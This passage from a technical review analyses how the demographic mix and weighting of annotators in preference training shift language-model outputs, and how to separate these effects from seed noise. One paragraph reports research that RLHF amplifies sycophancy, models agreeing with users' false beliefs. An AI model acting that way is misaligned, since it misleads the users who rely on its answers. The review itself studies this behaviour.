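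This can be converted into a change in share by comparing two models, each trained once on a different mix. If a single run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and chance alone makes them differ by more than $2.77s$ only one time in twenty. Dividing $2.77s$ by the slope of the agreement curve gives the change in share needed to produce a difference that large. The slopes below come from the published scores of individual Llama models.

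| Training stages | Agreement at two Democratic shares | Slope | Seed deviation | Change in share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.26 at 40%, 0.72 at 60% | 2.3 | 0.042 | 5.1 points |
| SFT, DPO | 0.24 at 40%, 0.75 at 60% | 2.6 | 0.023 | 2.5 points |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.24 at 40%, 0.70 at 60% | 2.3 | 0.025 | 3.0 points |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.22 at 30%, 0.74 at 80% | 1.0 | 0.036 | 9.6 points |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.25 at 40%, 0.77 at 60% | 2.6 | 0.056 | 6.0 points |

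So in the middle of the range, changing the share by 3 to 10 points is enough to have an effect that can be told apart from a change of seed. The experiment's 10-point step is just large enough in the noisiest row. A model that followed the reference line exactly would need a change of 21 points to match the largest deviation, 0.076.

These figures are probably underestimates. The pooled deviation includes corpora that came almost entirely from one group, where the score has little room to vary, so scores in the middle of the range are likely to be noisier. The curve is also steepest in the middle. If a model scores 0.97 at a 70% share, the remaining 30 points of share can add at most 0.03, which is too little to distinguish from most of the seed deviations. The researchers measured seed variation only on covered questions, where the response to a change in share is strongest.

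A change in share also matches the change in annotator weight only when each group votes as a bloc, as here, where moving 5 points of weight moves the vote by 5 points. In the earlier example, where 45% of one group and 75% of the other preferred response A, moving the vote by 5 points takes about 17 points of weight. Groups whose preferences are more alike need a larger change in weight.

### How a small majority can become a large one

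Policy optimization, the stage that trains a language model to earn high rewards, can amplify a majority even if the reward model has learned the vote exactly. In the closed-form solution given earlier, the reward enters through an exponential, so for two responses to the same prompt the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

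Since the fitted reward gap is the logit of A's vote share $p$, the exponential equals $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$, which is the odds of a vote for A raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows how often the trained model would choose A over B if the reference model chose them equally often.

| Vote for A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
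| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With $\beta = 1$ and an even-handed reference model, the output matches the vote, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. With no penalty at all, the best policy always gives the response with the higher reward, even if the vote was 51 to 49. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a voting rule, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way during policy optimization. (Their $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a large value there corresponds to a small one here.)

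The result depends on the reference model as much as on the vote. If the reference model gives A a 1% probability, a 60% vote for A raises that to 1.5% with $\beta = 1$ and to 37% with $\beta = 0.1$. Xiao and colleagues found that reference models are often this lopsided, possibly because two responses of different lengths have very different probabilities. They replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over several plausible responses. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cut the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

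Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the argument from single responses to any kind of behavior. They prove that optimization makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the reference model's responses. In a study of models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, they found that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common and predicted which way behavior drifted. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns agreement with users rather than groups of annotators.

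### Whether the mixture experiment supports this explanation

The exponential can't be the general cause of the amplification that Liu and colleagues measured, because SFT uses no reward yet amplified nearly as much as SFT followed by DPO. GRPO, the procedure closest to pure reward maximization, ran with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. In theory it should have produced the most extreme leans, but the procedures that ended in GRPO amplified least.

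Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had a weak effect because it learns from differences among the eight sampled answers, so there is little to learn when the model gives the same answer eight times. Consistent with this, Llama models trained with SFT entirely on Republican answers stayed Republican even after GRPO on a 100% Democratic corpus, presumably because they almost never produced a Democratic answer to reward. The formula describes where training would end with unlimited exploration, which this training did not have.

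DPO fits the formula better. The researchers used $\beta = 0.1$, and DPO models stayed fairly confident in their answers even when the corpus was evenly split, while SFT models did not. The exponential would produce this confidence if it turned chance majorities among a question's 25 rewordings into firm answers.

The formula also predicts how DPO should affect a model that already favors one answer. With an evenly split corpus, the reward gap is zero, so the model should keep its initial lean, and the DPO models mostly did. If the starting model favors one answer by 99 to 1, neutralizing that lean with $\beta = 0.1$ should require 61% of the corpus to favor the other answer. At odds of 999 to 1, it should require 67%. With $\beta = 1$, the required shares would be 99% and 99.9%. When Llama started from an all-Republican corpus, it became neutral after DPO at a 70% Democratic share. When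 it started from an all-Democratic corpus, it switched to favoring the Republican side between a 60% and a 70% Republican share.

That agreement is the experiment's best evidence for the exponential, but it comes from one value of $\beta$ and one model on one set of questions. Training that stopped well before the optimum might have produced a similar crossing point. Repeating DPO on the same corpora with $\beta$ at 1 and at several smaller values would distinguish the two explanations, because the formula predicts how far the crossing point should move as $\beta$ changes.

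## Comparing weighting effects with training noise

Liu and colleagues repeated part of their mixture experiment with three seeds, so they could estimate how much a group's share must change before the effect exceeds training noise. Most researchers who reweighted annotators trained each model only once, so judging their results requires knowing how much models differ when the annotators and their weights stay the same. Researchers studying the reliability of reward models have measured this variation for other reasons.

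### Twenty-five reward models from the same preferences

The most thorough measurement of training noise comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks used human preference pairs, one comparing summaries of Reddit posts and the other comparing chatbot answers for helpfulness.

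By pair accuracy, the 25 models were almost interchangeable.

| Parameters | Accuracy on summaries | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across the 25 models. Models with equal accuracy can still judge pairs differently. Two models that each get 30% of the pairs wrong could make the same mistakes and agree on every pair, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 60% of the pairs.

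The differences became clear when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models for best-of-N sampling. Given 16 candidate answers to a prompt, two reward models that differed only in their pretraining seed chose different answers more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at every model size. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time, so the reward models did agree to some extent.

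That figure is too high a threshold for most weighting experiments. Researchers usually start all their models from one pretrained model, so only the later seeds vary. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. The figure is more relevant when comparing weighting results across base models. The T5 models are also small and old, although the effect of the pretraining seed persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

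Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model with reinforcement learning and had the reward models rank samples of its answers every 2,000 steps. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. A weak penalty also magnifies the effect of annotator weights, because the trained model's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward. A comparison between weighting effects and noise is therefore fair only if both are measured in models trained with the same penalty.

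The choice of judge also affects the results, because each reward model rated its own best-of-N picks more highly than the other models did, and models with the same pretraining seed partly shared its overestimate. A reward model built on the same base as the reweighted model may therefore show an improvement that a judge with a different base would not.

### Ten scoring layers on one frozen model

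Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same preferences and measured how far their scores differed. They report this experiment in both *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), so neither paper replicates the other. Both papers use Google's Gemma-2B-IT as the base, about 50,000 preference pairs from the same public mixture, and 4,125 training steps followed by 2,060 more. Both also give 3.81 as the lowest median variance.

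The ten models are also less independent than the main text of either paper implies. According to the appendices, Banerjee and colleagues first trained a single reward model in the ordinary way. They then froze everything except its final scoring layer, added nine more scoring layers, and trained all ten on the same pairs. The ten models therefore share one internal representation and differ only in the 2,048 numbers that make up each scoring layer.

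They scored four test sets from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. For each prompt, they computed the variance, across the ten layers, of the preferred response's score and of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The table gives the square roots of the median variances, which are standard deviations on what the paper describes as a scale from 1 to 20.

| Test set | Score of the preferred response | Gap between the two responses |
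|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.95 | 1.17 |
| Hard chat | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Safety | 2.27 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning | 2.11 | 0.10 |

The second column matters little for preferences, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If errors in the two responses' scores were independent, the difference between them would vary more than either score. It varies much less, so most of the disagreement is a shift that the two responses share.

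The variation in the gap is what affects choices. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale and the average gap on a chat prompt is 1, a layer one standard deviation above the average predicts a 90% chance of preferring the better response, and one a standard deviation below predicts 46%. In the earlier example with two groups, reweighting 100 annotators to match the population moved the fitted gap from 0.16 to −0.08. This change of 0.24 is about half a standard deviation on hard chat, a quarter on safety, a fifth on chat, and more than two standard deviations on reasoning. Reweighting could therefore be easy to detect on some kinds of prompt and impossible to detect in a single run on others.

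These figures could overstate or understate ordinary training noise. They may understate it because ten full retrainings would also produce different internal representations, which would add disagreement. They may overstate it because the new layers may have trained too briefly to move far from their random starting values, in which case some of the spread comes from unfinished training. The optimizer moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. With a rate of 0.00001 that declines toward zero over 2,060 steps, the total movement is at most about 0.01, and common software starts such layers with random values of about that size.

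Noise also enters after the reward model is complete. In the 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, 80 times with the same reward function, the average of the ten layers. A larger reward model then scored the trained models, whose average scores had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.28. In 29% of the runs, the trained model scored no better than the model it started from. Some of the spread in scores comes from sampling the answers used in the evaluation. Their variant of PPO, which penalizes drift more where the ten layers disagree, raised the mean to 0.34, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 80 runs per method.

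### Seven released reward models

Reward models from different developers differ far more than models trained repeatedly with the same recipe. *Reward Model Perspectives* used seven public reward models to score the answer options of opinion questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared them with how people had answered. Agreement, which is 1 when the two distributions match perfectly, ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's 7-billion-parameter Pythia model across all PRISM participants taken together. Agreement varied more between reward models than between the groups of people they were compared with.

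The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On questions from Pew surveys, the models' rankings of 60 demographic groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and all seven models tended to agree most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This consistency varied by demographic attribute.

| Attribute | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
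| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Correlations over a few groups are crude. If the survey divides people only into citizens and non-citizens, the correlation between any two models' orderings is either 1 or −1. If five models had one order and two had the other, the average across pairs of models would be 1/21, or about 0.05. The lowest value in the table is therefore consistent with a modest majority of the models favoring the same group.

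Both findings may partly reflect how spread out the scores are. Suppose two models rank two options the same way, but one scores them 0 and 1 and the other scores them 0 and 5. The first gives the preferred option a probability of 73% and the second gives it 99%. If the public favors that option 60 to 40, the first model matches the public much more closely. Similarly, a group whose opinions are evenly divided will match any model with flat scores, which could keep the group order stable without any model having learned that group's views. A dummy model that gives every option the same score would show how much of the order arises this way.

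None of the seven models is a retrained copy of another, so the audit doesn't measure training noise. Its results suggest measuring the effect of annotator weights within a model, for instance by how much the gap between two groups' agreement with it changes. Comparing absolute agreement across models would mostly reflect which models the researcher picked.

### Separating weights from noise

Suppose a developer wants to know whether weighting PRISM participants to match the US population changes a model. The result of one training run, such as its win rate against the unweighted model, depends on the weights, the particular people who supplied the data, the seeds, and the questions and judge used in the evaluation. A good design holds the weighting rule fixed while varying the other factors, then varies the weights alone.

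Each condition needs several complete training runs with different seeds. If the method uses a reward model, each run should retrain it as well as the language model, since both stages add noise. Using the same seed for the weighted and unweighted models within a repetition takes no extra compute and may remove some of the noise, because both runs then see the pairs in the same order. Varying only the seed supports a conclusion about a single base model, so a more general claim requires several base models, such as the seven that Ali and colleagues used.

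**People.** A panel drawn by lottery adds variation of its own. If panels differ with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and seeds with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the average over $P$ panels with $S$ seeds each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{PS}.$$

Suppose that the standard deviations between panels and between seeds are both 2 points and the budget allows ten runs. Training with ten seeds on one panel gives a standard error of 2.1 points, because more seeds can't reduce the variation between panels. Training once on each of ten panels gives 0.9. Training twice on each of five panels gives 1.1 but lets the researcher estimate the two kinds of variation separately, which is worth the slightly larger standard error.

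Sana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several panels would reduce the variance, but they trained on one to follow the example of a citizens' assembly. Their panel size of 145 is the largest that the PRISM pool allows under their quotas, so participants with scarce attributes probably appear in almost every valid panel. Ten panels would therefore share many of the same older or less educated participants, and if those participants happened to be unusual, averaging would not correct for it. To include the uncertainty about who joined the pool, a researcher can draw a new pool of 1,394 people with replacement from the original one, recompute the weights, and retrain.

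Unequal weights change a model even when they have nothing to do with demographics, because they make training depend more on some people's quirks. The right control shuffles the weights at random among annotators. The set of weights doesn't change, so the effective sample size is exactly the same, but the weights are no longer related to age, religion or education. If some people supplied many more pairs than others, it is better to shuffle among people with similar numbers of pairs.

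In the example with 100 annotators, weighting the groups 90/10 lowers the share for response A from 54% to 48% and puts B ahead. As a control, assigning the same weights to random annotators leaves A's share at 54% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across shuffles. The 6-point drop from demographic weighting is 2.7 standard deviations. About 3% of the shuffles would also put B ahead, so a flip alone is fairly strong evidence that the demographics matter, but not proof.

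With real models, the researcher trains one model with the demographic weights and 19 with shuffled weights, each with its own seed. If the weights' link to demographics made no difference, the demographic model would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it would have the highest score 5% of the time. The spread of the 19 shuffled models includes seed noise, so the test needs no separate estimate of it. Sana and colleagues introduced demographic weights and switched from counting pairs to counting people at the same time. Shuffling separates the effects of these two changes, because the shuffled models also count people.

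The random panel suggested earlier is the noise baseline for quota panels, and the random split of raters is the baseline for models trained on one group's ratings. For models trained on one country's raters, the baseline is a model trained on the same number of people chosen regardless of country.

Resampling the judge's verdicts gives the uncertainty in comparing two particular trained models, but leaves out the variation from retraining. To include it, the researcher draws whole repetitions with replacement, then draws questions within each one, keeping all the judge's rankings of a question together, and recomputes the win rate each time. This works poorly with three or four repetitions, which are too few to estimate how widely results vary. It is then safer to compute one win rate per repetition and use Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated spread.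 If the win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval extends 5.0 points each way with three repetitions, 2.5 with five and 1.4 with ten.

### Controls in the published experiments

The table covers the experiments that changed whose preferences counted. A "random control" is a comparison that uses a similar amount of data but ignores the groups or the weighting rule.

| Experiment | Repeated training | New draws of people | Random control | What the uncertainty estimates cover |
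|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, choosing among 21 models | Not needed, no training | Yes, many | Yes for the sampling schemes, no for regions | Which people were sampled |
| Sana and colleagues, weights and panels | No, but three model sizes | No, one panel | No | The judge's verdicts |
| Ali and colleagues, one social group at a time | No, but seven base models | No | No | Base models, and seeds indirectly |
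| Lerner and colleagues, moderation classifiers | Yes, 20 data splits | Partly, through the splits | No | Data splits and retraining |
| Oh and colleagues, country reward models | Yes, three runs | No | Only for the filter | Order of the training pairs |
| LessWrong post, four country models | No | No | No, but it compared countries | Not retraining |
| Raj, relabeled PRISM pairs | Seven seeds for Mistral, one for Llama | No | No | Seeds, for Mistral |
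| Liu and colleagues, mixed proportions | Three seeds, party questions only | No, one answer per group | No, but an even mix as baseline | Seeds, party questions only |

No experiment has every control, and the random control is missing most often. Its absence matters most for larger effects, such as the lead of almost 12 points that Sana and colleagues' panel model had over the unweighted model. For small effects, such as their weighted model's 2-point lead, repeated training is more urgent.

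The missing controls also require different amounts of computation. Oh and colleagues could test each country's reward model on the other countries' pairs without training anything new. Ali and colleagues would need to train two more models for each base model and comparison, one on the ratings from each random half of the raters. The shuffled-weight test on the 8-billion-parameter model would take 19 more runs over all 57,750 pairs, which would be expensive for an academic group but not for a company that trains language models.

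### Repetitions needed to detect a 2-point edge

Sana and colleagues' weighted model won 52.0% of comparisons with the unweighted one. Suppose a team repeats the experiment $n$ times, retrains both models each time, and averages the $n$ win rates. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the win rate across repetitions, and $\delta$ the weighted model's true win rate minus 50%. The average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$.

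With the usual 5% threshold, the team calls the edge real if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. They want an 80% chance of reaching that threshold when the edge is real, which statisticians call 80% power. A normally distributed average has an 80% chance of exceeding a line that lies 0.84 standard errors below its true value. The true edge must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above 50%:

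$$\delta = 2.80\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{2.80\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For an edge of 2 points, $n = 1.96\,s^2$. The team would have to estimate $s$ from the same few runs, so the last column of the table uses the t-distribution, which requires a few more repetitions.

| Assumed variation between repetitions | Repetitions if the variation is known | Repetitions if the team must estimate it |
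|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 5 |
| 2 points | 8 | 10 |
| 3 points | 18 | 20 |

Each repetition trains two models, so 8 repetitions require 16 training runs. The values of 1, 2 and 3 points are assumptions, because Sana and colleagues report no repeated runs from which to measure the variation. Even 1 point is somewhat optimistic, because their interval of 50.6 to 53.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 0.7 points from judging alone, and each new pair of models would need new judgments. A total of 1 point would then leave only about 0.7 points for training noise.

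The three model sizes are the closest thing to repeated runs in the data. The Borda gaps between the weighted and unweighted models were 0.038, 0.045 and 0.076, with a standard deviation of 0.020. At 8B, a gap of 0.076 corresponded to an edge of 2 points, so 0.020 is roughly half a point. But three values give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and its 95% range, about 0.3 to 3.3 points, includes all three rows of the table. Treating the sizes as repetitions also makes the average gap just significant (t = 4.5, against a threshold of 4.3). This is mild evidence that the weighted loss as a whole has an effect, and it depends on the assumption that models of different sizes behave like reruns of one model.

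The true edge may be smaller than 2 points. For an edge of 1 point, the formula gives four times as many repetitions, which is 8, 32 or 71 depending on the assumed variation. A team that can run only three would probably not detect the edge, and that shouldn't count as evidence that the weights have no effect.

Training noise has been measured for reward models. Pair accuracy in the T5 experiment had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points on the preference tasks, so the difference between two independently trained models has a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. Detecting a 1-point gain in accuracy would then take up to 11 repetitions, and a 2-point gain would take 3. These figures include the effect of pretraining seeds, so an experiment with one fixed base model should need fewer. They also assume a fixed test set, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from which people supplied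 the test pairs. About eight Canadians supplied all 346 Canadian test pairs in the country experiment, so more seeds would have done little to make the results more certain.
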